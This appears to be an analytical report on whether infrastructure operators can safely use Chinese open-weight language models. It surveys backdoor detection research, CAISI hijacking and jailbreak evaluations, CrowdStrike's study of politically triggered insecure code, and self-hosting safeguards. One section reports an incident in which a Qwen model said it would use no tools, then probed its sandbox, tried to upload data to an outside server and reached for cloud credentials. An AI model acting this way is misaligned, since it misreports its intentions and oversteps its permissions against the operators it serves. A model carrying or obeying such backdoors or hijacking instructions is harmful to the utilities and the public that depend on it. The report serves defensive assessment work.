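Testers may sometimes find a backdoor by luck, because a trigger can be less exact than its maker intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports experiments in which words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful responses. But when Souly and colleagues gave their poisoned Llama models triggers that only resembled the real one, the models mostly behaved normally. The difference may come from how each team planted its backdoors, and a buyer would not know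 which kind a model might contain.

Automated audits, in which one AI agent probes another for odd behaviour, have a similar problem. *Diff Mining* (2026) points out that the auditor still has to think of the right situations to test, which is very hard when the hidden behaviour depends on a subtle context. Most recent research on detection therefore looks inside the model instead.

### Reconstructing the trigger

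Models memorise some of their training data, and the right prompts can make them repeat it. A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 uses such prompts to extract fragments of that data, some of which may come from the poisoned examples. It then tries the fragments as possible triggers and looks for unusual changes in the model's output and in its attention, the mechanism that weights earlier words when the model predicts the next one. The tester does not need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

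According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 (88%) poisoned models whose backdoor always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested. These were all research models with known backdoors, and they had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's R1.

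Thirteen clean models is a small sample for estimating the scanner's false-alarm rate. By the same reasoning as for the emails, a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all thirteen. False alarms matter because the scanner cannot repair a model, and the main recourse after an alarm, according to AI News, is to discard it. A utility that had spent six months building on a model would want to be fairly sure the alarm was correct before discarding it.

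A clean scan should reassure a buyer more about simple backdoors than about sophisticated ones. If a buyer thinks one model in 100 has a simple backdoor (an invented figure) and the scanner misses 12% of those, a clean scan lowers the buyer's estimate to about one in 800. The same result should barely change the buyer's estimate of the risk from a backdoor that a well-funded agency has tested against the public version of the scanner.

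The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) backdoored a model and found only weak traces of such memorisation in it, though their method could strengthen them.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method uses the model's weights to rank every word fragment in its vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. Khilar fixed the ranking rule in advance, then tested it on trigger designs built afterwards. The top-ranked fragment belonged to the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. A backdoor can therefore leave a mark in the weights that a computer can find, even though a person could not find it by reading them.

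Khilar tested the method on two very small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, with backdoors added by further training. He also tested it on eight models trained to resist it. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each of these models, but it no longer ranked first overall, and he does not yet have a fix. The method is therefore more useful against a careless attacker than against a developer who has read the paper and can train a model to resist it.

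### Watching the model's internal activity

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in the activity of a model's neurons that come just before bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes have reached an AUROC above 99% in controlled models with planted backdoors. This means that, given one prompt that is about to set off the backdoor and one that is not, the probe gives the dangerous prompt the higher score more than 99% of the time. Researchers trained some of these probes only on general examples of good and bad conduct, with no examples of the trigger.

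Even if a probe doesn't find the backdoor before the utility buys the model, it could monitor the agent in use and raise an alarm when the bulletin with the secret phrase arrived, perhaps in time to stop the command to the pumps. But if the agent took 10,000 steps a day and the probe wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the control room would get ten false alarms a day and might soon ignore them. Nobody knows whether a probe that works on a laboratory backdoor would also detect one designed by somebody who expected a probe to be used.

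*LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at Inria in Paris, examines how a hidden trigger works inside models with 1 and 8 billion weights. In these models, a fixed trigger causes a harmless switch from English to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activity down into simpler components called features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from similar harmless ones almost perfectly, but the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response to it. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change of language.

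The Inria team knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it. A buyer who suspects a backdoor can't make that comparison without knowing the trigger. The study is therefore better evidence that a backdoor has a recognisable structure inside the model than that such a buyer could find it.

### Comparing two models

Having an earlier version of a model makes it easier to see what someone has added. *Diff Mining* compares the scores that two versions give to possible next words to work out what the later training was meant to achieve. It detected hidden objectives, including in some cases where earlier methods failed.

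This would suit a company that buys a renamed derivative of Qwen and wants to know what the seller has changed. It would not help much if Alibaba had put a backdoor in the original, because both versions would contain it and a comparison might show no difference. A developer that controls all of the training also never has to release a clean version to compare against.

Haselhorst and colleagues partly address this by using a model from another source as the reference. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it until its internal activity matches the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a second set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models still differ. Prompts on subjects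 close to the trigger tend to rank highest, so a person can look for a pattern among the top results.

The researchers planted four backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B, including one that made the model answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. They also tested four more that other research teams had made. They scored how well the method ranked the prompts on a scale where 1 is perfect. The method scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while a random order would have scored between 0.17 and 0.31, depending on the model. They also trained backdoored models to evade the method, using one natural strategy, but this hid the signal only by weakening the backdoor.

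The same method detected political censorship in an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.16 for a random order. No researcher had planted the censorship, so this is a rare example of a detection method finding conditional behaviour that came from a real developer. But the researchers already suspected censorship, and they had made sure the second collection included a few groups of prompts close to the subjects of the hidden behaviours. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for Harry Potter and Chinese politics but less so for an arbitrary phrase in a weather bulletin.

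*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another approach, which trains the suspect model a little further on a small, fixed set of examples and adjusts only a limited number of its weights. In controlled experiments, this made models show hidden behaviours without the trigger, even when the examples had little to do with the behaviour. The paper does not settle how the method compares with others. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a set of models with planted hidden behaviours for such comparisons.

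Almost all these successes come from models of 14 billion weights or fewer, in which researchers had planted the backdoors. Researchers plant their own because nobody has a collection of state-made backdoors to practise on. A detection rate of 88% therefore applies only to researchers' backdoors. The rate for a backdoor made by an intelligence service is unknown and probably lower, because the service could choose a design that the published methods miss. The backdoor would still have to evade methods invented later.

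### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Customising a Chinese model with further training, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5, will not necessarily remove harmful behaviour hidden in it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that planted backdoors can survive ordinary safety training, and that some kinds of training can even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

Later work is somewhat more encouraging. When Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned model on clean text only, its language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The rate varied between experiments in ways they couldn't explain, and they consider earlier findings inconclusive on whether backdoors survive realistic safety training. Targeted latent adversarial training, a more specialised technique, disturbs a model's internal activity to bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional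 Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores whether training a model to forget known backdoors also removes unknown ones.

Even if one of these techniques worked, the buyer would have trouble confirming it. Researchers who planted a backdoor can type in the trigger afterwards to check whether it still works. A utility that retrains its copy on 5,000 old work orders doesn't know the trigger, so it can only repeat its 3,000 tests, which the model passed before retraining. Retraining may well lower the risk, particularly from a crude backdoor, but the utility cannot tell by how much. If the backdoor were designed to activate after further training, customising the model would set it off.

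### Has anyone found one in a released model?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a major released model, but some Chinese models do behave worse under particular conditions. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. The measurement does not show that anybody at Alibaba intended the difference.

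The incident that looked most like a backdoor came to light on 26 October 2026. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had asked another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warns, in effect, that running the weights yourself on a developer's laptop does not guarantee that data stays on site.

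Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal rule. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) notes that at this rate, a service handling 10 million agent steps a week could see up to 100 such attempts in that time. The utility's 3,000 tests would almost certainly have missed the behaviour. Cohere also gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it complete the line several hundred times. In 23% to 36% of cases, the completed command targeted an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys, which Cohere interprets as an attempt to grab credentials.

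Cohere says it cannot tell whether the upload was deliberate or left over from training. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) reports that researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought a training quirk was a more likely cause than espionage. Cohere sells competing models, and Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) calls it a rival, but anyone can download Alibaba's model and check Cohere's claim.

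The security company Check Point did so within three days. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes replaying the moment of the upload 64 times, cutting the recorded command off just before the destination and letting the model fill in the rest. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid (Wes, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, 2026). A model built to send data to one server in Beijing would presumably have named that server more consistently. In another replay, swapping the order of two transfer programs in an earlier command changed how often the model went on to contact the network.

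These replays start after the model has written that it would not use a tool and then begun to use it. Check Point acknowledges that this is a limit, since the replays can't show why the model began or how often it would do so on a fresh task. But the behaviour would be a strange backdoor, because it appeared at random in front of testers, sent nothing of value, and pointed to a server belonging to the developer's own parent company. Carelessness in training is the more likely explanation, although someone who wanted a deniable way to leak data might accept a fault that looked like carelessness. Wes concludes that companies should not give this model broad autonomous powers until somebody has investigated further, which seems right for a waterworks whichever explanation is true.

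## What tests of released Chinese models have found

Most published tests of Chinese models look for weak defences and political slant. Testers hide instructions in an email, reword a harmful request or ask about Taiwan, then compare the answers with those of American models. These tests would detect behaviour that depends on a secret trigger only by luck. Many of the figures in the American debate come from CAISI, the US government's evaluator.

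### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, compared three of the company's models (V3.1, R1 and an updated R1 called R1-0528) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), including some that were public and others that CAISI had built privately with universities and federal agencies. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, no government agency had previously published such a broad comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models.

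The agent hijacking result matters most for infrastructure. CAISI gave agents tasks in a simulated environment and tried to divert them from those tasks with malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average about 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over users' login details.

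The water utility's agent reads emails from strangers, so this weakness would expose it directly. But the utility can't tell from a ratio how often an attack would work. Suppose a malicious email fools an American agent 1% of the time and a DeepSeek agent 12% of the time (both rates are invented). If the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have an 18% chance of fooling the American agent at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰) and a 92% chance of fooling the DeepSeek agent (1 − 0.88²⁰). After 100 emails, the chance would be 63% even against the American agent. A better model gives the utility more time to notice the attack, but it would be unwise to let either agent stop a pump unsupervised.

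CAISI also found that, under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives compliance rates of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models on requests for material such as phishing messages and malware. One of the American models in the evaluation, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so openness alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

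Jailbreaking is a smaller problem for a utility than hijacking, because the utility's engineers have little reason to trick their own agent into writing malware. Jailbreaking would matter more if the utility put the model in a public chatbot.

The hijacking and jailbreaking results are strong evidence of weak security, but they do little to show that the weakness is deliberate. An intelligence service might well want an agent that follows outsiders' instructions. Neglect is still the more likely explanation, because any criminal can exploit the weakness, it embarrassed DeepSeek, and CAISI exposed much of it with a common technique.

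CAISI's third main finding was that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security trade site. The slant is presumably deliberate, given China's censorship rules, but it is not evidence of sabotage.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights instead of using the company's service, so its results apply to operators that self-host. GPT-5 and Opus 4 almost certainly did not run locally, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private, although TechRepublic describes all seven models as running that way. Any extra filters that the two companies add to their services may therefore have improved the American scores.

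Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company, which is weak support for a claim about foreign AI in general. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the findings would win votes for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, told Axios that Chinese models were "like Huawei on steroids". CAISI's superiors and allies clearly wanted DeepSeek to do badly, which is a reason to check the work. Other laboratories can check much of it because DeepSeek's weights are public, but they cannot rerun CAISI's private benchmarks.

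### Censorship in four languages

In December 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it then considered the most capable Chinese model. It asked the model political questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. For each question, CAISI had a list of Communist Party talking points and measured the share that the model's answer agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese-language score was similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

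CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so these percentages can't be combined with the earlier finding that DeepSeek repeated four times as many narratives. The percentages suggest that censorship is mainly aimed at readers in China. Some of the difference between languages may come from the training data, because much of the Chinese-language web is censored.

An American utility that works in English would therefore encounter less slant in Kimi K2 Thinking than a user working in Chinese would. But the utility's security manager would ask the model about hackers rather than Taiwan, and CAISI did not measure whether it leaves Chinese groups out of briefings on hackers. The manager could check this fairly easily by asking about groups that American agencies have already named.

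CAISI reported no hijacking or jailbreaking results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. This omission matters because American companies later came to favour Moonshot's models over other open ones.

The next evaluation had even less to do with security. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures had put the gap at about two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train for the test.

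CAISI also found that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In 2025, CAISI had found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35% less. The commerce secretary promotes American AI and is unlikely to have wanted the new result, so it is some evidence that CAISI does not adjust its figures to suit him.

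### Hijacking tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) describes a much more detailed hijacking test. CAISI put each agent in a simulated workplace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid attacks with four malicious aims in that material. It started with 31 publicly available attacks. For each combination of model, aim and type of material, it chose the attack that had worked best in practice runs and tested it on new scenarios.

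None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that invents new attacks, tests them against a particular model and keeps the most successful ones. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious aim and one type of material, with five runs per model.

GLM-5.2's perfect score on the public attacks is limited evidence that it would resist new ones, because a developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already online. In an earlier CAISI test of an American model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose dramatically when the testers designed attacks specifically for it. This is probably why CAISI (2026) wrote in its summary only that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially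 more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 clearly malicious hacking requests that CAISI sent it. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and that jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks to build a working attack on a known software flaw, without saying that the purpose was criminal, GLM-5.2 never refused, even though each task could run to 300 turns. It also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

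CAISI tested the closed American models with the filters their public users get, and the Chinese models without filters, as a self-hosting company would run them. This fairly compares what customers receive, but it understates the protection a careful operator could achieve, because a utility can add its own filters to GLM-5.2. CAISI acknowledges that anyone who wants to misuse the model can also remove its refusals.

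GLM-5.2 shows that not all Chinese models are easy to hijack. An operator that banned Chinese models based on the DeepSeek results alone would have excluded GLM-5.2 without testing it, while one that set a minimum score for every model might have accepted it, depending on how much resistance to newly invented attacks it required. CAISI didn't report on censorship in GLM-5.2, so an operator would have to test that separately.

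### A contest to hijack 13 models

American models can also be hijacked. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public contest in which more than 400 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the contestants made more than 250,000 attempts and hijacked every model at least once.

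That is an average of more than 19,000 attempts per model. CAISI measured how often attacks on DeepSeek worked, and a single success in so many attempts is a much lower bar, so the two results are compatible. Nobody has built an agent that can't be fooled, but some are far easier to fool than others. The models in the contest also differed sharply, and the more capable ones were not always safer.

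Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. A criminal who broke the best-defended agent could therefore probably use the same message against many others. A utility with a poorly defended model could fall to an attack designed for a different target. Some families of attack worked across many models and situations, possibly because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions.

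CAISI worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several leading AI developers to analyse the contest. The developers had an interest in making their models look safe, while Gray Swan may gain customers if companies worry about hijacking. These interests could bias the analysis in opposite directions, and the developers endorsed a result that reflects badly on all of them. CAISI's account does not identify the best and worst models, so readers can't tell from it whether Chinese models did worse as a group.

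### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as hacking tools

CAISI's two most recent evaluations of Chinese models examine what attackers could do with them. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

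The simulated network had no defenders, and an attacker faced no consequences for setting off an alarm, so a well-guarded power company would be harder to break into. But UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone gave it access, and many small waterworks presumably have such networks. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the hacking work.

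The best American models were much better at hacking in these tests, but the two institutes had switched off the models' outer filters to measure their abilities. The public versions have those filters on. A criminal might therefore get more help from a weaker Chinese model that never refuses than from a stronger American one that does.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, is the latest Chinese model for which NIST lists an evaluation. NIST's CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In a study for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test, while none of the same attacks worked on Claude with its safeguards on.

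Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had a strong incentive to publish that comparison, but others can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the model to secure their own systems. CAISI and Anthropic used different tests, so these results do not show whether Z.ai's safeguards got worse between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

The findings on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are about weak safeguards against misuse, so they have little bearing on whether a grid operator should use either model.

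### Gaps in the government's tests

CAISI has not put any Chinese model released since 2025 through the full set of tests it used on DeepSeek's early models. Apart from general ability, its evaluations up to July 2026 covered the following:

| Model | Published | Agent hijacking | Harmful requests | Political slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
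| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Only later, as a comparison for GLM-5.2 | Only later, as a comparison for GLM-5.2 | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No | Hacking only | No |

The DeepSeek figures describe three models that are now more than a year old, though people still cite them as if they described Chinese models in general. A utility considering Kimi K3 today has a government estimate of how well the model attacks networks, but no such estimate of how easily a stranger could hijack it. Alibaba's widely used Qwen appears in these evaluations only in the censorship test, where CAISI included one version as a comparison.

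CAISI's findings on the models in the table don't mention a search for backdoors. Yet NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the body under its new name, gives it the task of assessing foreign systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". CAISI may have searched without publishing the results, or it may be waiting for better methods, so operators can't treat a government evaluation as assurance that a model is free of sabotage. NIST also expects the centre to help ensure American dominance of international standards, an aim in tension with neutral testing.

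### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek's code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when its instructions mention certain subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This result looks more like a trigger than anything in CAISI's tests.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Before each task, they told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and they varied the end of that sentence. Some versions added who or what the code was for, such as a financial institution or an industrial control system. Others added a place or group, such as Taiwan, Tibet or the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Some added both. The researchers sent each task five times with each of the 121 versions,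 for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

The additions were unrelated to the task, so they should not have affected the code's security. Another AI model graded each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike employee graded 85 answers by hand to check the AI judge, which was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. The researchers ran R1's raw weights, so they can rule out a filter in DeepSeek's app as the cause.

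R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to its instructions, and 27.2% of the time when they named an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. CrowdStrike rounds this up to "almost 50%" and writes "up to 50%" at the top of its article, which readers could misread as meaning that half the code was unsafe.

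For comparison, the researchers present two unnamed open models from Western companies, one with 70 billion weights and a newer one with 120 billion. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives a rate of 16% for a Western model without any additions, so R1's ordinary code was only slightly worse than that model's.

Uren suspects CrowdStrike of picking out its most alarming results. The company gave an exact rate for the control system in Tibet, but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan customers. He assumes those rates were less striking.

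A rough calculation supports him on the size of the effect. Each version of the instructions produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. If the additions had no effect, the rate for any one version would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of up to about 2.5 percentage points. The highest of 120 such rates could easily reach 25%. If CrowdStrike chose the Tibetan control system because it had one of the highest rates, some of the 8.2-point increase is probably due to chance.

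Chance is much less likely to explain the pattern. CrowdStrike found that mentions of the Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, and a random effect would be unlikely to coincide with the subjects that Chinese censors care about most. The effect therefore seems real, but it may well be smaller than the headline figure.

The researchers also asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site worked and had a sign-up form and a control panel for administrators, but it never checked who was logged in, so any visitor could open the control panel. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When they asked for a football fan club's site instead, the flaws were much less serious.

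R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In its written reasoning, R1 sometimes noted that the group was sensitive, planned the program in detail anyway, and then ended with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". The name is misleading because the model only declines a request, and nobody can use this behaviour to shut down a system remotely.

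CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave a certain way on a narrow subject makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. If DeepSeek's training taught R1 to associate the word "Uyghurs" with something bad, the model might write worse code whenever the word appears, even though nobody intended it. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm this.

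The refusals are censorship, and the insecure code is most plausibly a side effect of it. A deliberate backdoor would make little sense, because the trigger makes flawed code only somewhat more frequent and is something an American power company would hardly ever mention. LaHood nevertheless told Politico that the study showed the Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". Uren thinks the technical findings do not entirely justify that claim. He also points out that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, has produced claims that Musk is fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, so American developers can also get strange results when they impose their views on a model.

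CrowdStrike found much the same pattern, often more extreme, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. A company could therefore get the problem from a model whose original weights are American. Booz Allen found that some Chinese models write worse code for users who seem to work for the US government. That result is similar, but it does not replicate CrowdStrike's because Booz Allen tested a different condition. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. But it published its full list of additions, which another laboratory could use to repeat the experiment on R1 with its own coding tasks.

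CrowdStrike's list of customers included "a critical infrastructure system", but the company did not publish a separate rate for it. For a utility whose contractor uses R1, the ordinary rate of 19% is the bigger concern. In a thousand pieces of code, about 190 would have security flaws without any mention of Tibet, and the worst condition in the study would add about 82. The contractor would have to review all thousand in either case, and would still have to do so with a Western model that had a 16% rate.

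## What changes when the operator runs the model on its own systems

The flaws that CAISI and CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek's models are in the weights, so a power company that ran those models on its own computers would still be exposed to them. Self-hosting removes some other risks, but which ones depends on where the model runs and what it can connect to. Running a Chinese model "in the United States" can mean renting it from an American cloud company or installing it on a machine with no outside connection, and these two arrangements offer quite different protection.

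### Three ways to run the same model

| Risk | Developer's hosted service | Same weights on a Western cloud | Same weights on an isolated local system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaves for the developer | Open: every request goes to the developer | Mostly closed, but the cloud company holds the data, and an agent with internet access could send some out | Closed while the isolation holds |
| The developer silently changes the model | Open | Closed to the developer, but the cloud company can switch versions | Closed: only the operator can replace the file |
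| A fault is already in the weights | Open | Open | Open, but the model can reach less |
| An outsider hijacks the model | Open | Open | Narrower: the attacker must get text into the system and has no direct way to get data out |
| A company or government cuts off access | Open | Partly open: the cloud company could withdraw the model | Closed for the installed version |

A model keeps its faults when it moves to a new host. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) tested models offered by European companies with questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan, and collected more than 4,400 answers in French, English and Chinese. Mistral, a French developer, also sells access to Zhipu's GLM, which answered with propaganda or a refusal 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% in English. These answers show censorship rather than sabotage, but a backdoor would survive the move to a French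 server just as easily.

A backdoor can still be triggered in an isolated model. The model needs input, and the trigger could be a part number in a technician's notes. It could also be a date, which an attacker wouldn't need to send. Isolation does limit the consequences, because the model can't contact anyone outside or receive new instructions over the internet.

An operator with its own copy of the model can also check that the copy hasn't changed. It stores a digital fingerprint of the file on a separate machine and checks the file against it each time the model starts. This would detect changes that an intruder or a disloyal employee made to the weights after installation.

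Not every operator can afford to run the model on its own systems. Webster points out that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A small rural electricity company would probably have to rent such a model from a cloud company or use a smaller one.

### Advice for control systems

The most detailed official advice for infrastructure operators is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA published it in December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. Operational technology (OT) means the devices and programs that monitor or control physical equipment. The advice is voluntary and covers models from any country.

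The agencies sort a plant's systems into levels, from the sensors and valves at level 0 to the business networks at levels 4 and 5. Typically, machine-learning models that make narrow predictions, such as when a pump will fail, work at levels 0 to 3, while language models work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the control network. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they are unreliable and sometimes make things up. American models have this problem as much as Chinese ones do.

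In one passage, the agencies remind operators that a foreign supplier is subject to its own government's laws and may have to follow directions that go against a customer's interests, but they do not name any country.

A hypothetical power utility downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to summarise maintenance logs, write code for substation controllers, and run an agent on the company network.

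### Summarising maintenance logs

Every night, the control network sends a copy of the day's logs to the business network, where the model summarizes them in one page. Data moves only out of the control network, which CISA and its partners prefer because it keeps the AI system from giving an attacker a lasting path into the controls.

The model can omit important information even though it can't switch anything off. Certain gases in a transformer's oil are an early sign of an internal fault. If the model left out readings of these gases whenever they came from a particular substation, the engineers might put off an inspection, and the transformer could fail months later.

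Limiting the model's permissions doesn't stop it from leaving a warning out of its summary. Human approval does little more, because the engineer approving the summary sees only what the model included. The utility could have an engineer reread a random 5% of the logs. If the model had suppressed warnings in 20 logs, the engineer would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰), but the chance would be only 5% if it had suppressed a single crucial warning.

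An ordinary alarm without AI would work better. It would flag any gas reading above a fixed limit, regardless of the summary, and would catch mistakes as readily as sabotage. It wouldn't catch a technician's remark that a cabinet smelled of burning, so somebody still has to read the comments on the most important equipment. The agencies warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it.

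With those checks in place, the model's origin matters fairly little for this job. A saboteur would have to wait for equipment to develop a fault on its own and then hope that nobody noticed it some other way.

### Writing code for substation controllers

The model next writes a program that opens and closes circuit breakers. A manipulated program might work normally in everyday use but restore power without first checking that no repair crew is on the line. It might also contain a flaw that lets a hacker take over the controller.

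Isolating the machine that runs the model gives almost no protection against bad code the model writes, because an engineer copies the finished program onto the controllers.

But code is much easier to check than weights, because people can read it. Anything hidden in the model must appear in the code before it can do harm. The utility should therefore have an engineer who didn't help write the program compare it line by line with a written specification. Automated scanners are not enough on their own, since Booz Allen found that Chinese models repeatedly wrote flaws that standard scanners missed. A second AI model could help with the review if it isn't derived from the first, since a derivative might have inherited the same fault.

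CISA and its partners advise operators to try an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic copies of the plant with real hardware attached, and only then in production. The same sequence suits AI-written code. On the test equipment, engineers can also set the clock two years ahead to see whether the code behaves differently.

Once the program has passed, the utility records its fingerprint and sets the controllers to accept only that file. From then on, the model cannot affect the breakers, even if its developer changes the next version.

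The weak point is the reviewers' time. A utility adopts such a model to write more code with the same staff. If it produces five times as much code with the same number of reviewers, each line gets a fifth of the attention. The utility might do better to write by hand the few hundred lines that protect people's lives and leave reports and screen layouts to the model.

### An agent with network access

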